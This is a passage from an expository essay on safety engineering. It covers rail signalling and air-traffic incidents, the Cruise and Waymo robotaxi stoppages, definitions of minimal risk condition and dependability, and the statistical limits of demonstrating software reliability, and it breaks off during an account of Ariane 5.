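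Many systems also have a state between full service and none, in which they still provide part of what their users need. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call this a degraded mode in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. For example, a pacemaker might stop adjusting to the patient's activity and pace at a fixed rate. The length of an interruption also matters. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. It had enough momentum and mechanical control to keep flying during the interruption, and the pilot did not notice. A car on a public road is harder to classify, because whether it can stop safely depends on where it is.

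### Restarting after a safe stop

In the voting table, a false trip is costly but not dangerous. But someone has to restart the system afterwards, and the restart can go wrong, as it did in an incident on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales.

The Cambrian Coast line has no signals beside the track. A computer in the control centre at Machynlleth radios each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits. The computer reset itself 10 to 12 times a year, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Its designers had chosen a reset as the safe response to conflicts and other exceptional events.

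On the evening of 19 October 2017, a train requested a stretch of track that the computer had already given to another train. The computer reset, successfully holding three trains until staff resumed normal working.

A reset erased the temporary speed limits from the computer's memory but not the permanent ones, so a second computer had to load the temporary limits again. The part of the second computer's program that did this had crashed, probably because of a corrupted database. The designers had provided a check in which signallers compared the limits on a screen with a printed list before letting trains run. But the screen depended on the same part of the program, so it still showed the limits from before the reset, all marked in green as correctly applied.

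Four trains ran without the temporary speed limits the next morning. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where a limit of 30 km/h was meant to give people on the crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported that his display was wrong.

The shared part of the program, which RAIB calls a single point of failure, defeated the check much as identical software defeats a backup. The manufacturer had already avoided the problem on a French high-speed line by storing temporary limits in memory that survived a reset. It did this for convenience, because track maintenance staff would otherwise have had to verify the limits after every reset.

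If a system restarts $n$ times a year and each restart has a small chance $r$ of being dangerous, the yearly chance of a dangerous restart is roughly $nr$. Reducing false trips therefore makes such a system safer as well as more reliable, even if every stop is harmless.

### Alarms that people switch off

Frequent false alarms also give people a reason to disable the protection. At Guam's airport, radar software called the minimum safe altitude warning was meant to alert controllers when an aircraft flew too low. It produced so many nuisance alerts that FAA staff restricted it. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) traces the change to software prepared in March 1993, which limited the warning to a ring 54 to 55 nautical miles out. The restriction was meant to last only until someone found a better solution, but it took effect in February 1995 and the next version of the software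 kept it.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 struck high ground on its approach to Guam. The FAA's accident page, *Boeing 747-300*, reports that 228 of the 254 people on board died. In conclusions reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the NTSB estimated that an unrestricted warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact. That was long enough for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to climb. The NTSB named the captain's handling of the approach and his crew's failure to monitor it as the probable cause, and the restricted warning as a contributing factor. A message from the tower would have given the captain a chance to save the aircraft, but it might not have been enough, because he also failed to react properly to an automatic callout in his own cockpit.

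The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with its settings adjusted to reduce nuisance alerts. In October it still produced an average of 18 nuisance alerts a day, or more than 6,500 a year. If one aircraft a year were in real danger, a controller would see thousands of false alerts for each true one. Nuisance alerts were a real problem for staff in 1993, but their solution removed nearly all the protection.

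Factory workers also defeat guards and interlocks. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, most of them occupational safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on the rest. They named troubleshooting most often as the task. Of those surveyed, 25.7% knew of an accident that defeating a safeguard had caused at a company where they worked or which they supervised.

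These figures are estimates by people who chose to answer, and they do not give an accident rate. Most of the safeguards were probably working as designed but got in the way, rather than giving false alarms. Still, inconvenience seems to matter. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less.

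A simple extension of the voting arithmetic shows how much this can cost. If people bypass a protection system for a fraction $b$ of the time, and it otherwise misses a demand with probability $m$, then

$$P(\text{miss}) = b + (1-b)\,m$$

For the one-out-of-two system, $m$ is 0.0001. If operators bypass it 1% of the time, it misses about 0.0101 of demands, slightly more than a single channel misses when nobody bypasses it.

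Bypassing can also reverse the choice between voting rules. The fraction of demands missed was 0.000198 lower for one-out-of-two than for two-out-of-three, an advantage that about 1.7 extra hours of bypass a year would cancel. One-out-of-two makes 67 times as many false trips, and if those lead staff to bypass it for two hours a year longer, two-out-of-three is safer. This calculation assumes that emergencies are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which understates the risk of bypassing, since people often bypass a system when the equipment is already malfunctioning.

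### Reliability when it is needed

An unreliable plant can be safe only if something dependable stops it. If real demands arrive at a rate of $D$ a year and the protection misses each with probability $m$, dangerous events occur at a rate of

$$D \times m$$

Mostia uses the first factor to argue that a more reliable plant is safer. Equipment that breaks down less often makes fewer demands on its protection, so halving $D$ halves the danger. This argument is right for breakdowns that require a shutdown, but it doesn't cover hazards that arise while every component is working.

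By the same formula, an $m$ that is acceptable in one setting may be far too high in another. With one demand a year, an $m$ of 0.0001 means a missed shutdown every 10,000 years on average. In a railway's train detection system, every passing train is a demand, so with 200 trains a day the same $m$ would leave about seven trains a year undetected.

Train detection failed on the Washington Metro on 22 June 2009. The system used track circuits, which send a signal through the rails to a relay. When the signal arrives, the relay energises and the system treats the track as vacant. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and keep the signal from reaching the relay, so the system treats the track as occupied. A broken wire also stops the signal, so the design is fail-safe against that fault.

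The track circuit was not fail-safe against a stray signal. The NTSB found that a transmitter near Fort Totten station produced an unwanted oscillation, which leaked through the equipment rack into the receiver. The receiver responded to it as it would to the signal from the rails, and the relay showed vacant track while a train was standing there. The next train hit the standing train, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train.

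Five days earlier, a crew had replaced a part of that circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. In the NTSB's tests, the oscillation did not prevent detection at 30% or at 60%. After the replacement, the circuit kept switching between vacant and occupied when no train was present. The crew stayed to watch the first train of the morning. Their leader said the circuit had detected it, but recorded data indicated that it had not.

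IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure* reports that the Metro's monitoring was producing about 5,000 alarms a week for track falsely shown as occupied, which delays trains, and about 3,000 for track falsely shown as vacant, which can cause a collision. Managers still gave malfunctions in the train control system a low priority. Train operators had not reported trouble with the circuit at Fort Totten because they were used to briefly losing their speed commands and carrying on.

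## Robotaxis that stop: when the safe state is not safe

A robotaxi has no driver, so when something goes wrong it must reach a safe state by itself. Railway signals keep other trains away from a stopped train, but a car stopped on a public road can block traffic or be hit, and moving it out of the way can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman 20 feet while trying to pull over. In December 2025, stopped robotaxis obstructed streets in the same city.

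### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the safe state of an automated vehicle its minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering association SAE defines the levels of driving automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates SAE's definition as a condition to which a user or a driving system may bring the vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when it cannot or should not complete a trip. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) gives reasons for ending a trip, including a breakdown, a failure of the driving system, and leaving the conditions the system was designed for. A robotaxi operates at level 4, so it has to reach this condition without human help.

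The reasoning behind stopping, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, explain it, is that a vehicle that moves less is less likely to hit something. Stopping is also possible when much of the vehicle no longer works. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ranked its cars' responses by how much driving ability remained:

| What still works | What the car does |
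|---|---|
| All driving functions, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns for repair |
| Driving, with reduced performance | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| Only part of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| None of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Cruise therefore preferred to stop at the roadside and treated stopping in a traffic lane as a last resort. This is sensible as long as the car can reach the roadside safely, but calling the stopped state a "minimal risk condition" doesn't guarantee that it can. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that SAE's document disclaims safety as part of its scope.

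### The crash at Fifth and Market

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. The engineering firm Exponent analysed what happened next, and Cruise (2024) filed that analysis with a California regulator. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit a pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
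| −7.9 | With the cars now moving on green, a pedestrian steps onto the far crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the robotaxi's lane and pauses in the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
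| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds makes the car begin another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

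Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, because the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. A human driver might have done no better at this stage. Exponent allows two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 seconds were available.

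After the impact, the robotaxi compares much less favourably with a human driver. Exponent says an attentive driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### The wrong picture of the impact

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by what the car had hit and where. After a frontal impact like this one, the car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side impact that seemed less severe, it was meant to make an "outermost lane stop", pulling over out of traffic.

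The software estimated the location of the impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidars, which measure distance with lasers, detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

A second error concerned the car's own position. It was already in the outermost lane, so it had nowhere to pull over to. But its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, and the software did not accept the place as suitable. As Exponent describes the decision, it amounted to

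$$\text{pull over} = \text{side impact} \land \lnot\,\text{already in a suitable place}$$

The software evaluated both conditions as true, but both were false. If it had evaluated either one correctly, the car would probably have stayed still. Recognising that the object was a person would not have helped, because the software already treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when selecting its response.

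Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a side impact. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted as specified on false information, but that information came from a wrong sensor reading. A camera on the left side of the Cruise car showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

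If the car was required to stay still after any frontal collision with a person, it failed to meet the requirement, but if it only had to stay still after detecting such a collision, it complied. A test that gave the planner a "side impact" signal and checked that the car pulled over would have passed. The accident is therefore a less clear example of safe-looking requirements leading to harm than the landing at Warsaw, where the software had correct readings of the wheels.

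The dragging ended when a monitor for vehicle faults detected that the wheel speeds differed too much and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

### Moving or waiting after a collision

Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around its cars. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already begun to pull over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for such staff after any collision, and should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. His follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that waiting for confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

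Waiting also has a risk, since another vehicle may hit the stationary car. Let $q$ be the chance that someone is trapped, $h$ the harm of moving in that case, and $w$ the expected harm of waiting. Moving at once is better only if

$$q\,h < w$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such collision in 100 traps a person, and that dragging them has a severity of 100. The expected harm of moving is then 1. On a slow city street, where the chance of a second crash is 1 in 1,000 and its severity is 10, the expected harm of waiting is only 0.01. On a motorway, where the chance is 1 in 20 and the severity is 100, it rises to 5, and moving is better. The right response therefore depends on the road as well as the collision.

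Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been pushed towards moving quickly by criticism of earlier cars for blocking traffic, as when a line of its robotaxis came to a standstill in the city's North Beach neighbourhood in August 2023. He has no evidence from the design records, but such pressure would explain why the company automated a movement that a cautious driver would have postponed.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads on 24 October. The department found that the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it. It also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pull-over at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's lawyers concluded that the company's staff had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

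In November Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless units. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives an estimate that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was

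$$1 - e^{-5/100} \approx 5\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - e^{-5/10} \approx 39\%$$

The accident may have been bad luck, or the estimate may have been too low, and a single event isn't enough to tell which. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. The company later shut down, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025).

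### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped mid-ride. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several standing in the street with hazard lights flashing.

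Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion, which Waymo blamed mainly on the outage.

A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, the last of which will wait seven and a half minutes. Each request may be reasonable, and one car waiting at a junction does little harm, but a power cut makes many cars send requests at once, much as a shared fault makes several protection channels fail together.

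Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It did not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so a success rate cannot be calculated from its report. Even at a 99% success rate, about 70 crossings would have failed, and each failure could have left a car blocking a junction.

San Francisco's emergency management department advised residents to stay at home, according to Waymo. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that hundreds of police and fire crews directed traffic by hand while the stationary robotaxis made the congestion worse. Waymo said it paused its service to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles, but did not say whether its cars had already delayed any. The service resumed on Sunday evening.

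Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. Within days of the power cut, it was updating its cars with more information about regional outages so that they would wait less and cross dark junctions more decisively. Cruise's earlier software correction, by contrast, was meant to make a car stay put. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures, coordination with the mayor's staff, and updated training for emergency crews.

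### When stopping counts as success

A car waiting for an answer has not necessarily ended its trip, so it may not formally be in a minimal risk condition. But the event raises the same question of whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as reaching a safe state.

In a 2022 essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, law professor Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes the condition a driving system can attain, given its own limitations, from the condition people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is all the system can do and all people should expect. If a collision with a deer destroys the system's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the car itself could still be driven to the shoulder. Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, though not necessarily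 a blameworthy one.

Without this distinction, a car always achieves the minimal risk condition, however badly it stops, because the condition is whatever state the system can achieve. By Smith's test, many of the December stops would probably count as failures, since the cars were in working order and the limitation was in how Waymo operated them.

The definition also determines which harms count. SAE's wording mentions only the risk of a crash, whereas BSI's refers to a collision "or other loss", so a delayed ambulance counts only under BSI's. In 2026 a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. Tandon and colleagues report that it obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away by hand. The car hit nothing, so a count of collisions would omit the incident.

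Other stoppages followed that year. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Nobody was hurt. Within days, the federal regulator was pressing developers to stop their cars from impeding emergency services, Leong (2026) reported in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*.

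### Two standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as intended but are inadequate for the situation. ISO (2024) calls this area the safety of the intended functionality.

A lidar that breaks and reports a false distance falls under ISO 26262. A working lidar that cannot see a person lying against the bumper falls under ISO 21448. In terms of the earlier equation, where $S$ is the set of behaviours that meet the specification and $f$ is the share of departures from it that are hazardous, the division is roughly

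$$P(H) = \underbrace{P(H \cap S)}_{\text{ISO 21448}} + \underbrace{f\,(1 - R(t))}_{\text{ISO 26262}}$$

The match is only rough because engineers can write a specification in terms of the real world. If a specification requires the car to detect everyone near the bumper, the lidar's blind spot violates it even though nothing has malfunctioned.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies, ISO 21448's term for inadequacies that are not failures. The lidar's poor view of the pedestrian fits that description well. The December queue fits too, because the confirmation procedure worked as Waymo intended but could not cope with an outage of that size. The mislabelled map is harder to place, since the data were wrong but no component had broken.

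An engineer who checked the Cruise car only for malfunctions before the accident could have found nothing wrong. Exponent found no software fault, but Cruise reported what US recall law calls a "defect" in its collision software because the cars' response created a safety risk.

### The case for stopping

The companies have good reasons to keep a stop as the default response to a failure. A car that has lost its sensors or its main computer may be unable to do anything more complex, and driving on without knowing what is ahead could kill someone. Most alternatives also depend on the software interpreting the car's surroundings correctly, which it has often just failed to do. Waymo's requests for confirmation reflect this caution, because a wrong guess at a dark junction could be far worse than a delay.

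In the Cruise accident, the car had already stopped, and it would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed there. When emergency crews arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep it in place. The danger came from leaving one stopped position for another that the designers ranked as safer. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) makes the general point that a manoeuvre aimed at a minimal risk condition can still be unsafe if it takes no account of the surroundings.

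The case for stopping is weaker when the car stays stopped. Tandon and colleagues point out that stopping relies on traffic being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. Traffic can't do so when an ambulance needs the lane or dozens of cars stop together. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes cases in which the car stops as designed, and a remote operator must then choose between leaving it in a dangerous place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Tandon and colleagues propose remote guidance and ways for cars to follow gestures and spoken instructions from police and fire crews. These measures could make stops much shorter, but they would have to work during a power cut, when many cars need help at once.

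## The case for treating safety as a kind of reliability

Many engineers would say the Cruise car failed, even though it pulled over as its designers intended, because nobody wanted it to drag an injured woman along the street. They regard safety as a kind of reliability that counts only failures that cause serious harm. Defenders of this view have defined their terms carefully and have a way to measure safety by testing.

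### Safety as an attribute of dependability

Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, introduced the concept of dependability in 1985. Rushby explains that the new word covered reliability, safety and security together and avoided the technical meanings that the older terms had acquired. Avižienis and colleagues, who include Laprie, define dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Its attributes include reliability, which is continuity of correct service, and safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A failure is catastrophic if its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, and minor if the two are about equal.

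The taxonomy's definition of failure matters most here. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and the specification only describes that function. A system therefore fails if it departs from the specification or if it follows one that "did not adequately describe the system function". In the second case the fault is in the specification, just as a coding error is a fault in the program. The taxonomy covers both the unwarranted assumption about the weight on the wheels in the A320's braking logic and the omission in Mars Polar Lander's software specification.

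Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, derive a measure of safety from these definitions. They group the states in which a system works correctly with those in which it has failed without catastrophe, and call the whole group safe. If $T$ is the time to the first failure of any kind, and $T_c$ the time to the first catastrophic one, then

$$R(t) = P(T > t), \qquad R_c(t) = P(T_c > t)$$

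$R(t)$ is reliability and $R_c(t)$ is safety, or "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures". Every catastrophic failure is also a failure, so the first catastrophic failure, at time $T_c$, can't come before the first failure, at time $T$, and $R_c(t)$ is never lower than $R(t)$. On these definitions a system can be safe but unreliable, like a railway signal that often fails by turning red, but it cannot be reliable and unsafe.

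That seems to contradict the English reactor, whose computer followed its instructions perfectly. The difference is in what the behaviour is compared with. Let $F$ be the set of behaviours that people actually need from a system, as opposed to $S$, the set that meets the written specification. If people need the system to stay out of hazardous states, then no behaviour is in both $F$ and $H$, and the earlier equation for the probability of hazardous behaviour loses its first term:

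$$P(H) = f\,(1 - R_F(t))$$

Here $R_F$ is reliability judged against $F$, and $f$ is the share of departures from $F$ that are hazardous. The reactor's behaviour was in $S$ but not in $F$, so it counts as a dangerous failure.

Leveson's gun is not a counterexample either, because reliability holds only under stated conditions. Avižienis and colleagues want a specification to state which failures are acceptable in a given use environment, so showing that a gun is acceptable in the desert does not show that it is acceptable in a mall.

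### The number of tests behind a claim

If safety is a kind of reliability, engineers can estimate it by testing. For example, a reactor protection system fails dangerously when it misses a demand, meaning a plant condition that requires it to act. Testers simulate demands drawn at random from those the plant might produce and count how many the system misses. They ignore false trips, which interrupt service.

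Let $p$ be the unknown chance of a miss on each demand. As with the Therac-25's treatments, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a miss is $(1-p)^n$, if the demands are independent and $p$ stays the same. To claim that $p$ is below some value $p_0$ with 99% confidence, the testers need enough demands that a system as bad as $p_0$ would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all:

$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.01 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

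For a claim of 1 in 1,000, this gives

$$n \ge \frac{-4.605}{-0.0010005} \approx 4{,}603$$

Making the claim ten times stronger requires ten times as many tests. The last column assumes that each simulated demand takes ten minutes.

| Claimed chance of a miss | Where the figure has applied | Demands needed without a miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | Software-based protection at the Sizewell B reactor | 4,603 | 32 days |
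| $10^{-4}$ | Best figure that British nuclear guidelines allowed for safety-critical software | 46,000 | 320 days |
| $10^{-7}$ | Sizewell B's protection as a whole | 46 million | 876 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | Protection of a later reactor proposed for Britain | 4.6 billion | 88,000 years |

The first row is practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the Sizewell B figure with high confidence. The target could be this modest because the reactor also had a hard-wired secondary system. If the two systems failed independently and the secondary had a $10^{-4}$ chance of missing a demand, the chance of both missing it would be $10^{-7}$. But the shared causes of failure that invalidate the voting calculation would invalidate this one too.

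### A billion hours

Some systems run continuously, so their requirement is a rate per hour. Regulators of civil aircraft ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. If the rate $\lambda$ is constant, the chance of $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and a claim that $\lambda$ is below $10^{-9}$ with 99% confidence takes

$$t \ge \frac{4.605}{10^{-9}} \approx 4.6 \text{ billion hours}$$

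One copy of the software would need to run for about 526,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would need 53 years, and any change to the program in that time would make it unclear whether the earlier hours still counted.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described this problem long before their 2022 letter, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They point out that the requirement itself is reasonable, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a rate of $10^{-9}$ gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The difficulty is showing that a particular program meets the requirement.

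They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. For an observer who begins in near-complete ignorance and has seen $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. To have even odds of another billion hours, an observer must already have seen it run for a billion without failure. An observer who starts with more confidence in the program can end with more, but then the conclusion comes mostly from the starting belief.

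Debugging doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause errors most often tend to be fixed first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault.

A development method's good record also helps only a little. If a method has produced an adequate system in all of $n$ past projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After twenty successes in twenty projects, the chance that the next system falls short is still about 5%. Hardly any method had a record even that well documented. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate such extreme requirements for complex software before it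 went into service.

Readers often thought Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny this and say that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence people want. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment, such as whether it recognises every wrong output, then became more important than the number of tests.

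Such doubts can swamp a very small number. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers are 99% sure a system's failure rate is $10^{-9}$ per hour, but allow a 1% chance that a mistake in their analysis has hidden a rate of $10^{-6}$. The rate they should expect is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-6} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

That is eleven times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

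### The 2022 exchange

The 2022 letter was a reply to Daniels and Tudor, two British software engineers who reject failure rates for most software. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), they object to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. They imagine a program with a counter that works up to 65,535, then wraps round to zero and produces a wrong output. The first 65,535 runs succeed, which by the testing formula would support a failure probability below about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence, but the next run fails. Another imaginary program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without trouble for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

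Daniels and Tudor also question whether a million copies running for an hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. The formula treats them alike, but a million one-hour runs would never reach a fault that takes two hours to develop. The 53-year estimate for ten thousand copies also depends on the two being equivalent.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that a tester who knows a program depends on the date, and doesn't sample the dates on which it will run, has made a textbook mistake. They say methods for programs with stored values have existed since at least 1997. They also defend the simple formula for reactor protection, where demands are rare and one is unlikely to affect the next. Daniels and Tudor accept that the formula may suit a simple interlock with no memory of earlier runs, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. But the example of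 the Therac-25 still has some force, because testers have to know what to sample, and nobody had thought to test that machine at the moment its counter rolled over.

The two sides agree that nobody can demonstrate the most extreme targets by testing before service. Daniels and Tudor propose following DO-178, the aviation standard for developing software, and using mathematical proof where practicable. They point to nearly 30 years of good experience with the standard. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this appeal to experience is itself a loose statistical argument. They don't deny that the record is impressive, but they object that success with past aircraft gives only a certain probability that the next type will do as well, and nobody has calculated that probability.

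Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument, at least for modest targets. Abandoning statistics at Sizewell B would have discarded a strong result because it could not support a claim a million times stronger.

### Objections to the definitions

As Rushby objected, defining failure by the required service can hide dangerous requirements unless real but unwritten requirements also count. He accepts that people may recognise these only with hindsight, provided there is some way to tell when a system has "gone wrong". Avižienis and colleagues likewise accept that people may recognise a failure only after it has happened, and they say failures can be "subjective and disputable".

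An accident investigator can judge in hindsight what counts as a failure, but a tester needs a definition before testing. Suppose two people test the English reactor's software on a simulated gearbox alarm. One compares the valve positions with the instruction to leave everything as it was, and records a success. The other watches the temperature of a simulated reactor and records a dangerous failure. The formula works with either count. With 4,603 successes of the first kind, it would give 99% confidence in a reliability figure that leaves out the actual danger.

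Rushby also objects to defining catastrophe relative to the benefit of normal service. Under that definition, if the output of Leveson's polluting chemical plant were valuable enough, the plant could poison its neighbours for years without this counting as a catastrophe, because the harm would not exceed the benefit by orders of magnitude. Defining safety by deaths, injuries and damage, regardless of what the plant earns, easily fixes this.

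The polluting plant is harder to describe with a single number. Under the taxonomy it is not safe, and if staying clean is part of its function, it isn't reliable either. But a manager who hears only that the plant is "unreliable" could reasonably send someone to look for breakdowns. The taxonomy keeps reliability and safety as separate attributes partly for this reason, and it states that attributes such as availability and safety can conflict.

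In her *Communications of the ACM* column, Leveson argues that failing to meet requirements is different from being hazardous, except in a system whose only goal is safety. She adds that even air traffic control has other goals, such as handling more flights. A reactor protection system comes close to the exception because a missed shutdown is both a failure of its main function and a hazard, though operators also want few false trips. The best success of the statistical approach, at Sizewell B, therefore involves a system that almost fits Leveson's exception.

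Probabilistic risk assessment, which she criticizes, is a different method from testing. Assessors usually estimate the reliability of each component and combine the results. She says most such assessments include only random hardware failures, assume these failures are independent, and leave out accidents in which working components interact badly. She thinks the method suited the simple hardware of 50 years ago but doesn't suit systems that contain software and people making complicated decisions. The Therac-25's fault tree and Boeing's estimates for MCAS both had gaps of this kind.

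A test of the whole system avoids part of that criticism. A missed shutdown counts as a failure whether it came from a broken relay, a coding error or a bad requirement, so testers don't need to list the causes in advance. Littlewood and Strigini themselves criticise models built from components, which can miss omissions in the specification. But whole-system testing has a problem similar to the one Leveson raised, because testers have to choose realistic demands and recognise a dangerous result. Avižienis and colleagues conceded in 2004 that evaluations of safety against accidental design faults were widely considered unfeasible or not significant. They had defined the quantity clearly but had no accepted way to calculate it for complex systems.

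### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on 4 June 1996, at a height of about 3,700 metres, then broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Its two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, had both shut down. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a summary by the European Space Agency, puts the end of normal behaviour at 36 seconds. BTW Media describes the chain of errors that the board established, which ran as follows:

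1. Each unit had a function that aligned it before launch. On Ariane 4, a timing requirement kept this function running after lift-off. Ariane 5 had no use for it by then, but engineers kept the requirement so that the two rockets would have the same software.
2. The function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal speed. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 in early flight, so the value grew much larger.
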